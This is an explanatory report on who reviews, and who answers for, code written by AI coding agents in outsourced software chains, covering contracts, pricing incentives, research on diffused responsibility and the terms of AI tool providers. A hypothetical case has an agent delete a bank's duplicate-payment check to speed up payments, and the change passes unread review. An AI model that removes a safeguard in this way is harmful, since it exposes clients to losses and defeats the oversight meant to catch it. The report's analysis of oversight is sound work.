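# Who Reviews and Answers for AI-Written Code in Outsourced Software Work

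## How does AI-written code reach a client through several companies?

Software outsourcing means paying another company to build or maintain software. Banks, airlines, insurers and government departments all do this. India's IT industry, which does much of the work, earns about $315 billion a year, according to *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026). Its engineers now do part of this work with coding agents, AI systems that plan, write and submit code changes with little step-by-step direction. The code may pass through several companies before anyone depends on it. If it fails, those companies have to settle which of them should have caught the fault, and which must repair it or pay for the damage.

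### The companies in the chain

Five kinds of company can take part. The client orders, runs and depends on the software. A services vendor contracts with the client to build or maintain it, and may pass part of the work to a subcontractor. The engineers who do the work get their coding agent from a tool provider. The agent runs on an AI model that a model provider trains and serves. One company can fill two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent.

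In a hypothetical case, a bank pays a services vendor $6 million a year to maintain its payments software. The vendor passes one module to a subcontractor for $600,000 a year, and the subcontractor pays $40,000 a year for a coding agent that runs on another company's model. One of the agent's changes removes a check for duplicate payments. The change passes every automated check and goes into use, and the bank loses $9 million. That is one and a half times the vendor's annual fee, 15 times the subcontractor's and 225 times the annual price of the tool, so how the contracts divide the loss matters a great deal to each company.

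| Company | What it sees | What it controls | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client (the bank) | The working software, its customers' complaints, its own losses | What it orders, what it accepts, when software goes live | Income from banking |
| Services vendor | The bank's requests and the code that goes into each release | Who does the work and what it delivers | $6 million a year from the bank |
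| Subcontractor | Its own module and the tasks that the vendor sends | The agent's instructions and the checks on its own changes | $600,000 a year from the vendor |
| Tool provider | How customers use the agent, and whatever code its terms and settings let it keep | The agent's design and default settings | $40,000 a year from the subcontractor |
| Model provider | The text that the agent sends to the model | The model's training and behaviour | Usage fees from the tool provider |

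In this chain, the people who understand the business are far removed from those who see the code changes. Staff at the bank know why a payments system has to catch duplicates, but they seldom look at individual code changes. The subcontractor's engineer sees the changed lines but may never have spoken to anyone at the bank. The tool and model providers know most about how the agent behaves in general, but almost nothing about what this module is for.

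Real projects already have much of this structure. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) describes one in which Odyssey Logistics was the client, Cognizant the vendor, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, the tool provider. Seven Cognizant staff used Devin to convert old code for the client's OdysseyONE platform. Cognizant reported that the team delivered about a third more work and that the client saved a net 37 per cent compared with the conventional approach. These results measure speed and cost and do not indicate how many faults the converted code contained.

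### From request to live use

This section assumes that outsourced code goes through the same steps from request to merge as in-house and open-source code. Outsourcing adds handovers between companies and formal acceptance by the client.

The change begins when someone at the bank reports that payments slow down at the end of each month and asks the vendor to speed them up. The vendor's staff trace the delay to the subcontractor's module and send the task to the subcontractor. By then the task is a few lines in a ticketing system that describe the delay but not why earlier engineers built the module as they did.

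An engineer at the subcontractor gives the task to the coding agent. The agent searches the repository, which holds the code and its history, and finds a step that compares each payment with recent ones before sending it. The step takes time on every payment, so the agent deletes it, runs the existing tests and writes a short description of the change. But payment systems may resend an instruction when no confirmation arrives, and the deleted step stopped the second copy from going out as a second payment.

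The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others can review before it joins the shared code. A pull request normally shows the old and new lines together, below the author's description. Opening it triggers automated tests and scans that run on each change, often called continuous integration (CI). Each test checks whether the code does what the test's author expected in one particular situation. Nobody had written a test that sends the same payment twice, so every check passes even though the software has lost a safeguard.

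Review means examining a code change for faults before accepting it. A reviewer can comment, request changes or approve. The reviewer may be the engineer who gave the coding agent its task, a colleague, someone at the vendor, or a review agent, which is an AI system that examines code changes and reports faults or approves them. Both people and review agents miss some faults. Repository settings determine how many approvals a change needs and from whom, and a team can set the number to zero.

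Once the change has whatever approvals it needs, someone merges it into the shared code, and other engineers build on it. The subcontractor hands its module to the vendor, which combines it with work from other teams and delivers a release to the bank. A large release can contain hundreds of merged changes. The bank often receives a working version with a summary of what is new, and a deleted comparison deep inside one module may not appear in that summary.

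Acceptance is the client's formal agreement that a delivery meets the contract. The bank's staff might run a set of agreed scenarios, such as one domestic and one foreign payment, and sign if the results match. A signature commonly triggers payment to the vendor and starts a period in which the vendor must repair faults without charge. The bank, or the vendor acting for it, then deploys the release, putting it into live use. Nothing goes wrong until a connection drops and the system resends its unconfirmed payments, some of which had already gone through, so the bank makes those payments twice.

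### Reviewing code and answering for it

When people ask who is responsible for AI-written code, they often mix up who reviews it with who answers for it, meaning who owes an explanation, a repair or money when the code fails.

Reviewing code well requires access to the change and enough understanding of it. Answering for code is an obligation to someone else, created by a contract or by law. A review agent can examine the change, but it cannot take on that obligation. One company may review the code while another answers for it. The vendor may owe the bank a repair for code that none of the vendor's own staff has read. An engineer at the subcontractor may read every line and still owe the bank nothing, because the engineer has no contract with it.

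Contracts break the obligation down into particular promises:

- A warranty is a contractual promise about the quality of what a company delivers, for example that the software will work as the specification describes.
- An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim, such as a lawsuit over copied code.
- A liability cap is the most that one party can have to pay the other under the contract.
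- A flow-down clause makes a vendor impose the client's requirements on its subcontractors. If the bank wants a named engineer to approve every payments change, it needs such a clause for the rule to reach the company where the agent does its work.

Lawyers who draft outsourcing agreements now address separately who reviews AI-written code and who answers for it. The *AI & Outsourcing Series* from Morgan Lewis, an American law firm, lists the terms that companies are increasingly negotiating. Some require human oversight of critical decisions or impose duties to test, validate, audit and monitor AI. Others cover failures, such as insurance and indemnities for poor AI performance. A contract can include one kind without the other, but an indemnity doesn't assign anyone to review the code, and a clause that requires human approval may not settle who pays when the approver misses something.

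Older contracts may do neither job well because, as Morgan Lewis point out, they often assumed that human judgement would stay central to the service. A bank that signed in 2021 would have had little reason to ask that a person read each change, since people were writing the changes. In *AI agents*, a guide from the Australian law firm Allens, Mottau and McNamara advise clients to find out whether their vendors already use AI without contract terms to govern it, and to get a clear view of which tasks fall to agents and which to people. They also warn that vendors often try to pass the AI supplier's terms through to the client, which can undercut what the client has negotiated.

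### How far services firms use coding agents

The clearest figure comes from Cognizant, whose chief executive, Ravi Kumar, told investors in October 2026 that AI assisted more than 50 per cent of the company's software development at the end of the third quarter, Gandharv reports. A year earlier, Kannan (2025) reported in *Cognizant raises 2025 revenue growth guidance* that AI wrote 30 per cent of the company's code. The two figures do not establish a trend, because AI-assisted development can include code that a person writes with AI suggestions, whereas the 2025 figure refers to code that the AI itself wrote.

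Other firms publish figures that can be mistaken for measures of adoption. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that AI work brought in 10.5 per cent of Infosys's revenue in the September quarter of 2026, up from 8.2 per cent in the quarter before. That is a share of what clients pay for, and it does not show how Infosys engineers write code. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of the company, told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues, when discussing the industry's habit of hiring large numbers of junior programmers, "With coding agents, we no longer need basic coding".

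The AI laboratories have signed partnerships with the largest vendors. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT firm, announced in June 2026 that 50,000 of its staff would use Claude. Its product teams for banking, financial services and insurance would use Claude Code for software engineering, according to IANS's *TCS to empower 50,000 associates with Claude AI* (2026). HCLTech followed in October with a business unit for Anthropic's products. Cognizant has set up a group of more than 25,000 people for Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Cognizant Forms Claude Frontier Capability Group of More Than 25,000* (2026). It also has a group of the same size for OpenAI's products and 18,000 staff who work with Google's Gemini, though these groups may overlap.

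These announcements contain a few details about checking. TCS offers its "governance, controls and implementation expertise" to help clients use Claude confidently in live systems, which places at least some of the checking with the vendor. *HCLTech Sets Up Anthropic Business Unit* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that HCLTech is putting Claude Code into AI Force, its platform for IT support and code repair, and promises human oversight for high-impact changes. Someone or something must first sort the changes by impact. The deletion in the bank's module was submitted as a speed improvement, so it might well have been classed as low-impact.

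Headcounts and certificates are a poor guide to review. None of the published figures gives the share of AI-written code that a person reads before delivery. The figures also come from very large listed companies, while review in the bank's chain is most likely to fail at a small subcontractor, which may publish none.

### How payment affects the incentive to review

Most outsourcing contracts set the price by adding a margin to the cost of staff, as Mottau and McNamara explain. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours the vendor's staff work. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum for an agreed piece of work, however long it takes. Under outcome-based pricing, the fee depends on usage or delivered results.

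Coding agents strain the hourly model because they reduce the hours worked. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives the example of three engineers doing work that used to need five. Some clients who see this happening seek new terms before the contract ends. Some ask for price cuts of 25 to 30 per cent, and others ask for more work at the same price or a share of the gains. A 25 to 30 per cent cut would cost the bank's vendor $1.5 million to $1.8 million a year, at least two and a half times what it pays the subcontractor. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Dhruvaraj that such renegotiations were becoming more common but were not yet widespread, and that most involved large clients able to measure AI productivity.

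New deals include the sharing of AI savings from the start. People familiar with the terms told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that Cognizant and the lorry maker Daimler Truck agreed in February 2026 to split the savings from AI. Under a 2025 agreement with the German utility E.ON, HCLTech receives no payment for the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and specific business outcomes. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, complained that some rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 per cent over five to seven years and guaranteeing their prices on that basis.

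Malik (2026), in *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*, found that pure outcome pricing is still a small part of the industry's revenue, and Infosys had seen no significant increase in it. The highest figures come from outside software engineering. In the TCS segment that handles finance, human resources and other business services, for instance, about 80 per cent of contracts depend on outcome measures. The broader move away from hourly billing has gone further. Fixed-price and transaction-based work brought in nearly 58 per cent of Cognizant's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up more than five percentage points from four years earlier.

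A vendor's incentive to review code depends on who pays for the extra hours. Under an hourly contract, the vendor can bill the client for review at a profit, but it has less reason to find faults early because it may also be able to bill for repairs. Under a fixed-fee or outcome-based contract, each hour of review reduces the vendor's profit, and the vendor recovers that money only if the review prevents a cost it would otherwise have paid.

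Suppose that reviewing one change costs *c* and lowers the probability of a serious failure by *q*, and that such a failure costs *L* in total. Review is worthwhile for the chain of companies as a whole when *qL* is greater than *c*. For a vendor on a fixed fee that bears only a share *s* of the loss, review is worthwhile when *qsL* is greater than *c*. If the loss is the bank's $9 million, and we assume that a careful review costs $200 and prevents one such failure in every 10,000 changes, each review avoids an expected loss of $900. A vendor that bears a tenth of the loss saves only $90, so it is $110 worse off per review. With these assumed numbers, the vendor has to bear more than about 22 per cent of the loss before review saves it money. The fear of losing a $6 million client also increases the vendor's incentive to review, as a larger share of the loss would.

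Gain-sharing can also weaken the client's resistance. If a contract counts saved review hours as productivity, client and vendor both profit in the short run when people stop reading the code. This is an argument from incentives, and the reports on these deals do not measure review before and after the pricing changed. Some evidence also suggests that vendors are not yet desperate for savings. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* that the large Indian firms mostly held or improved their operating margins in the September quarter of 2026, with TCS at 24 per cent and Infosys at 21 per cent.

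Payment by results could also encourage vendors to review code more carefully. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that services firms must move from delivering projects to underwriting operational outcomes. A vendor that underwrote the bank's payments would bear most of the $9 million, so it would have a strong reason to look for the missing check. But this depends on what the contract measures. If the vendor's fee rose with the number of payments processed per hour, the agent's change would have increased the fee until someone found the duplicates.

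## Why does each company assume that another one checks?

A company that loses money on every review has a reason to skip it, but a company can also skip a review in good faith because it believes another company has done it. In the bank's case, the subcontractor's engineer might expect the vendor to test the whole release. The vendor might expect the subcontractor to have read its own changes, and the bank might assume from the delivery that both had done these checks. Each belief is reasonable, but together they let the change that deleted the duplicate check go through unread.

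Researchers have described several ways such beliefs arise, but hardly any studied outsourced software. Their evidence comes from government, AI engineering, nuclear power and psychology experiments, so applying it to the bank's chain is an inference.

### Many hands

The oldest account comes from political theory. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He argued that the usual answers, which blame either the person at the top or the whole organisation, distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether that person acted freely and knowingly.

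In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, where teams write software together and build on components from other organisations. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that she identified it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Coding agents make it easier to blame the computer, because the agent did write the faulty change.

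People in large organisations often defend themselves by saying that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) points out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible. The excuse is even weaker in a chain of reviews, because any careful reviewer could have stopped the bank's faulty change, so each missed review was necessary for the failure.

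Companies in the chain are more likely to say they thought someone else had checked. By Thompson's standard, ignorance is no excuse if it is negligent. A manager who did not foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. A vendor that presses its subcontractor for speed would therefore struggle to claim surprise when the subcontractor skimps on review.

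### What each company can see

A company may have no way to find out whether another company has checked the code. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but may know nothing about anyone further away.

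Each company in the bank's chain can see only two steps away, so the bank and the model provider can each see as far as the subcontractor. The vendor can see every company except the model provider, and the tool provider can see every company except the bank. Only the subcontractor can see all the others, and it earns a tenth of what the vendor earns.

Knowing that a partner exists is also very different from knowing what it checks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why the user of an AI system may not learn of risks that arose earlier in the chain:

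- Companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons.
- A company may not realise that it has created a risk.
- The risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact, so that it appears only in use.

The instructions given to an AI model illustrate the last problem. Each company can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in such a chain can see only the prompts it wrote. If the tool provider instructs the agent to prefer short, fast code, the subcontractor's engineer may never know that this instruction influenced the deletion.

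Outsiders have trouble seeing these chains too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps links between about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents. Private deals don't appear in such documents, and the map is most complete around the large model providers. It probably wouldn't include a small subcontractor's $40,000 subscription.

But the accountability horizon fits coding agents imperfectly. Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about AI services that run inside a live application, such as facial recognition, where the customer cannot inspect the model. A coding agent produces code that anyone with access can read and test. The bank could ask to see the changes to its payments module, so what it can see depends partly on what it asks for in its contract.

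### Where engineers place the responsibility

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI about the harm that AI systems might do. The participants included employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. They readily acknowledged possible harms, but almost always thought that dealing with them was a job for someone outside their own team.

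One engineer built a machine-translation demonstration from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because others had written it. He also did not consider it his job to deal with biased translations, because he expected the next engineer to know about the problem. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus stress that he seemed to be stating a fact rather than making an excuse.

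They trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also leads engineers to treat anything outside their module as someone else's concern. The technical lead at a virtual-reality company was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users. Another participant did no work on responsible AI because nobody had given him time for it. When such work did not fit into anyone's module, teams often left it undone or passed it to contractors.

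Outsourcing adds a contract at the boundary between modules, which probably strengthens the habit. But the interviews were about social harms such as bias and military use, and engineers may feel more responsible for bugs in their own code. The interviews also recorded what people believed, not how much anyone checked. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier interview study, found a similar pattern in which developers said they were committed to preventing harm but ultimately left the main responsibility with their users.

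Some participants did look beyond their own module, usually because they knew the people affected or feared for their reputation. One team tested its body-scanning product on its own members and talked openly about how it made them feel. People working in the bank's chain have few such contacts with those their work affects.

### Who gets the blame

When something does go wrong, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and run it.

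Elish's main example from industry is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on the reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

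The engineer who approves an agent's change is in a similar position. The bank's records would show the engineer's name on the approval, alongside passed checks that didn't detect that the software had lost a safeguard. The vendor might blame or even dismiss the engineer, but the contracts separately determine which company pays.

The crumple zone may also affect what companies do before a failure. If managers expect the named approver to take the blame, they have less reason to ask whether that person had time to read the change. Elish studied accidents and their press coverage, so this effect on incentives is an extrapolation from her work.

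### When changes outnumber reviewers

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, apply these concerns directly to coding agents. They separate two things that a reviewer needs. Authority is the formal right to make a decision, such as approving a merge. Capacity is the ability to understand the change well enough, in the time available, to take responsibility for it. That requires time, attention and access to the code and to knowledge of what it is for. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision *D* as follows, where *E* stands for any person or organisation:

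Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

In words, the decision happened, and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

Romanchuk and Bondar then compare two rates. In a given period, *G* is the number of changes that need approval and *H* is the number that reviewers can properly verify. While *G* is no greater than *H*, reviewers can understand what they approve. As *G* grows, they have less time for each change. Once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor *τ*, they have less than the minimum time needed to understand a change. They still approve changes, but they go by signals such as a row of green ticks. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. An approval record looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change.

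Suppose agents at the subcontractor submit 200 changes a week and a careful review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing every change carefully would take 150 hours, but the reviewers have 30 hours in total. They can review 40 changes carefully, so *G* is five times *H*. They could review those 40 and approve the other 160 unread, or they could spend nine minutes on each of the 200. If it takes at least 15 minutes to understand a typical change, *τ* is 3, and ritual review begins above 120 changes a week.

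Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated checks, the usual response, can make things worse. Checks give reviewers more signals but no more time. Because a green tick is much quicker to read than a code change, reviewers under pressure rely on the ticks and look at less of the code. Over time they may also lose the habit of reading it, which lowers *H*. Some checks are also weaker than they look. In one of the paper's illustrations, a program searches the agent's output for the words "tests: pass" and accepts them as proof that the tests ran.

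A change can fail when everyone has followed the rules but nobody has understood it. The reviewer can then cite the passed checks, and the people who maintain the checks can show that each one worked as specified.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* presents an argument with schematic examples and no data. It states that its conclusion follows from its assumptions and needs no empirical validation, so the assumptions are worth testing.

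One assumption is that review stops working below some minimum time, but quick reading may still catch some faults. If careful review catches 70 per cent of faults, carefully reviewing a random 40 of 200 changes catches 14 per cent of all faults. Spending nine minutes on every change would do better if it caught one fault in six. A later section covers measured review rates, which bear on whether it does. Carefully reviewing the riskiest 40 changes could catch even more, provided that reviewers can recognise them.

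The claim about automated checks is also less certain than the paper suggests. A reliable check for one kind of fault frees reviewers to look for others, which could raise *H*. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better tools can move the threshold, but they argue that agents can always produce enough changes to exceed it again. In outsourced work, the client can limit this to some extent because it decides how much to order and can refuse to accept more than its staff can examine.

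The argument also assumes that each change needs its own human approval and that nobody owns a whole batch of changes. Giving someone that ownership is one of the remedies the paper proposes. The argument further assumes that a mistaken merge is irreversible or damaging. Teams can usually undo a merge before release, but the bank may struggle to recover a payment it has made twice.

In a chain of companies, though, the problem can arise even when reviewers have plenty of time. The subcontractor's engineer has the authority to merge the agent's change but may not know why the duplicate check matters. Someone at the bank knows why but has no say over the merge. The bank decides whether the release goes live, but it does so without seeing the code. Even with only one change a week, when *G* would be far below *H*, there could still be a responsibility vacuum.

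### Whether more layers of checking help

The bank's chain has several layers of checking, such as the subcontractor's review, the vendor's tests and the bank's acceptance. If these three each catch 70 per cent of faults independently, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. This is a strong argument for several layers, but only if each company checks as carefully as it would alone and the layers don't tend to miss the same faults.

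| Checking arrangement | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|
| One careful layer that catches 70% | 30% |
| Three independent layers, each catching 70% | 2.7% |
| Three independent layers, each relaxed to 50% | 12.5% |
| Three independent layers, each relaxed to 30% | 34.3% |
| Three layers, each catching 70%, but none able to see one fault in five | 20.2% |

Extra layers of review help less if the reviewers at each layer check less carefully because the others exist. If each of the three layers catches less than about a third of faults, together they miss more than one careful layer would. But each layer would have to lose more than half its effectiveness to reach that point.

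After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could increase the risk in three ways. In common-mode error, one cause defeats several layers of protection at once. In social shirking, people make less effort because others are also on duty. In overcompensation, people who feel better protected take more risks. A vendor that ships larger releases because the client also tests them would be overcompensating.

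The best-known evidence for shirking comes from experiments on bystanders. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One voice, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent when they believed one other person was listening and to 31 per cent when they believed four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Each group had only 13 to 26 students.

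The calculation used for the layers of review also applies to these figures. If five listeners each have an independent 31 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one helps is 84 per cent. That is almost exactly the chance with a single listener, so the four extra people do not make help more likely.

Later research broadly confirms that a person is less likely to help when others are present, but makes it less clear that the victim is worse off. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect, and by less in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in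 during about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

Code review is probably more like the intercom experiment than an emergency on a street, where people can see both the danger and whether anyone else is helping. Nothing draws attention to a missing safeguard, and the companies in the chain, like the students in their separate rooms, cannot see whether the others have acted. But reviewers have a professional duty that the students lacked, which may make them less likely to leave the job to others.

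Other work on redundancy gives qualified support for extra layers. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, observe that backup components rarely fail independently, so adding one generally lowers the risk but seldom halves it, as some managers believe it does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error.

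The last row of the table suggests that common-mode error may be the bigger danger in the bank's chain. In that row, each layer still catches 70 per cent of all faults, but one fault in five is invisible to every layer, perhaps because nobody wrote down the requirement. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the share of missed faults by less than 0.2 percentage points. A different kind of check that caught only a quarter of the invisible faults would reduce that share by five points. For example, someone at the bank who knew why payments get resent could write a test that sends the same payment twice. That test would have caught the deletion, though it would miss most other faults.

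## What do the makers of models and coding tools promise?

When the subcontractor bought its coding agent, it accepted the tool provider's terms. Such terms usually give the customer the rights to the generated code and leave the customer to check it. Providers promise very little about whether the code works.

Business customers usually sign different terms from private users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover companies that use its models and related tools. OpenAI supplements its services agreement for businesses with its *Service terms*, last updated in November 2026. A new version of the May 2025 agreement took effect in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, an online archive of companies' terms, the new version kept the ownership clause, the exclusion of indirect losses and a 12-month liability cap.

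Cursor's *Terms of Service* apply to companies that use the coding tool without signing a separate master agreement. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to the company's announcement (Cursor, 2026). The tool became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Ownership and the duty to check

All three providers give the customer whatever rights they hold in the generated code. These promises bind only the provider and its customer, so the bank gets the rights only if the subcontractor passes them to the vendor and the vendor passes them to the bank. Other people may also have rights in the code, and OpenAI warns that output from its code-generation features may be subject to third-party licences, including open-source ones.

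Customers must also check the output. Anthropic makes them responsible for evaluating whether output suits their use case, "including where human review is appropriate". OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible" for all use of the output and for evaluating its accuracy. Cursor's users agree to evaluate its suggestions and to bear all the risks of using them.

These clauses set no standard for the evaluation. Under Anthropic's wording, the subcontractor could decide that a change labelled as a speed improvement needs no human review.

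Customers take on more duties when they give an agent more freedom. For agentic features, OpenAI requires the customer to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Cursor allows users to let the tool run code without confirming each step, but those who do must have safeguards, testing and monitoring in place.

### Defects and liability caps

Anthropic and Cursor supply their services and the output "as is", meaning they promise nothing about quality. OpenAI promises that its service will broadly match its documentation, but not that the output will be accurate. OpenAI would have kept that promise if its agent searched the repository, ran the tests and opened a pull request as documented, even though the agent deleted the bank's duplicate check.

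Even if the subcontractor found grounds for a claim, all three providers exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap their liability for other losses. A provider could argue that a loss two companies away from its customer is indirect.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate the output | Customer | Customer | User |
| Promise about the quality of the output | None | None | None |
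| Liability cap | Fees from the past 12 months | Payments from the past 12 months | Payments from the past 6 months, or $100 if greater |
| Cap on a $40,000 annual subscription | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Indemnity for copyright claims over output | Yes, for paid use | Yes, for API and Enterprise customers | None in the standard terms |

A payment of $40,000 would cover about 0.4 per cent of the bank's $9 million loss. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, whereas the only written exception to Anthropic's cap is for indemnities. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows.

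When the tool provider buys its model from another company, the model provider's liability cap depends on what the tool provider pays it for all customers, which could be millions of dollars. But the tool provider owes the subcontractor at most $40,000, so it has little loss of its own to claim from the model provider.

### Why a copyright indemnity does not cover a defect

Anthropic will defend a paying customer, and pay any resulting judgment, if a third party claims that the customer's authorised use of the service or its output violates intellectual property rights. The liability cap does not apply to this promise. OpenAI makes a similar promise to customers of its programming interface (API) and Enterprise plans.

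Such an indemnity applies to claims that code copies someone's work or otherwise infringes their rights. The bank's complaint is that the code made payments twice. That error could cost $9 million even if the agent's change were entirely original and gave no copyright holder a reason to sue.

The protection is limited even for copyright. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer has modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Engineers routinely edit generated code and merge it into an existing system, so a literal reading would exclude much ordinary programming. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. Anthropic's promise covers the subcontractor, which is its customer, but not the bank.

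Sometimes the customer has to indemnify the provider. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to "Customer Content", which includes output as well as input. The cap does not limit this obligation. If the bank sued OpenAI over the deletion, OpenAI could try to recover the cost from the subcontractor.

### How typical these terms are

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted their clauses into four groups: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegation to automated systems. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

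The providers of all nine tools give users rights in the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. They differ more on indemnities. Replit, for example, requires users to cover its losses from their use of the platform, while OpenAI protects some business customers against copyright claims.

Treude argues that these documents treat delegation as ordinary use. Under them, a user is as responsible for a change that an agent planned, wrote and submitted as for a single line that a tool suggested. Treude considers this coherent when a person supervises closely, but less clearly adequate when an agent makes larger changes alone.

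The sample is less suited to outsourced work because Treude read Anthropic's consumer terms and, for OpenAI, the Terms of Use and the Service terms but not the main business agreement. This does not undermine the main conclusion, since both companies' business terms divide responsibility in much the same way as the terms Treude read.

### Matching the duty to the steps of the work

Provider terms apply the duty to output in general, while engineers deal with particular pull requests and merges. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined whether the terms fit that work. They archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, including product documentation for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, GitHub's descriptions of its own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

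They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. For each tool, they recorded who may act at each event, who acts and under what identity, who must check, and what record remains. They recorded who bears the consequences only once per provider, because no policy document assigns responsibility for each event separately.

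Five of the nine workflow events, including review and merge, do not appear in any of the policy documents. Words for the other four appear, but with other meanings, such as assigning a contract rather than a task.

The product documentation describes more controls. Of 18 mechanisms that Farrag and Saber tabulated, 15 hold back work until a check happens. But according to the documentation, 13 of those 15 are controls that customers turn on, turn off or may be able to bypass.

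Farrag and Saber's main finding is that none of the collected documents describes a record showing that users fulfilled their duty to verify. The documents describe only records of actions, such as an approval, which a review done only as a formality also produces.

GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate output before use. Farrag and Saber found no such express duty in the three documents that GitHub itself publishes for business customers who buy in volume. They did not retrieve the Microsoft product terms that those documents refer to, and they note that the law can impose a duty even if a contract leaves it out.

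### How reliable the mapping is

A second person, who had not seen the original labels, classified some of the mechanisms again. Farrag and Saber measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the two people agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. They agreed on 12 of 13 decisions about whether a mechanism compels a check. They would have agreed on about 60 per cent by chance, so κ is 0.81. On whether a person performs the check, they agreed on 11 of 12 decisions, and κ is 0.75.

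These figures are imprecise because there were so few decisions, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals start at 0.44 and 0.28. Both disagreements concerned the same GitHub control and led Farrag and Saber to discover that their archive had failed to retrieve the page describing it.

The agreement figures do not cover the result about missing records, which is a claim that something is absent from the documents. Farrag and Saber had made eight other claims of absence, and readers who had not made them refuted five. Saber, who joined the study after the first round of coding, refuted four of them, and a later audit refuted the fifth.

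One of the mistakes in the first reading was overlooking a restriction on merges in Claude Code's documentation. Saber found it on a page about "auto mode", in which the tool by default blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved.

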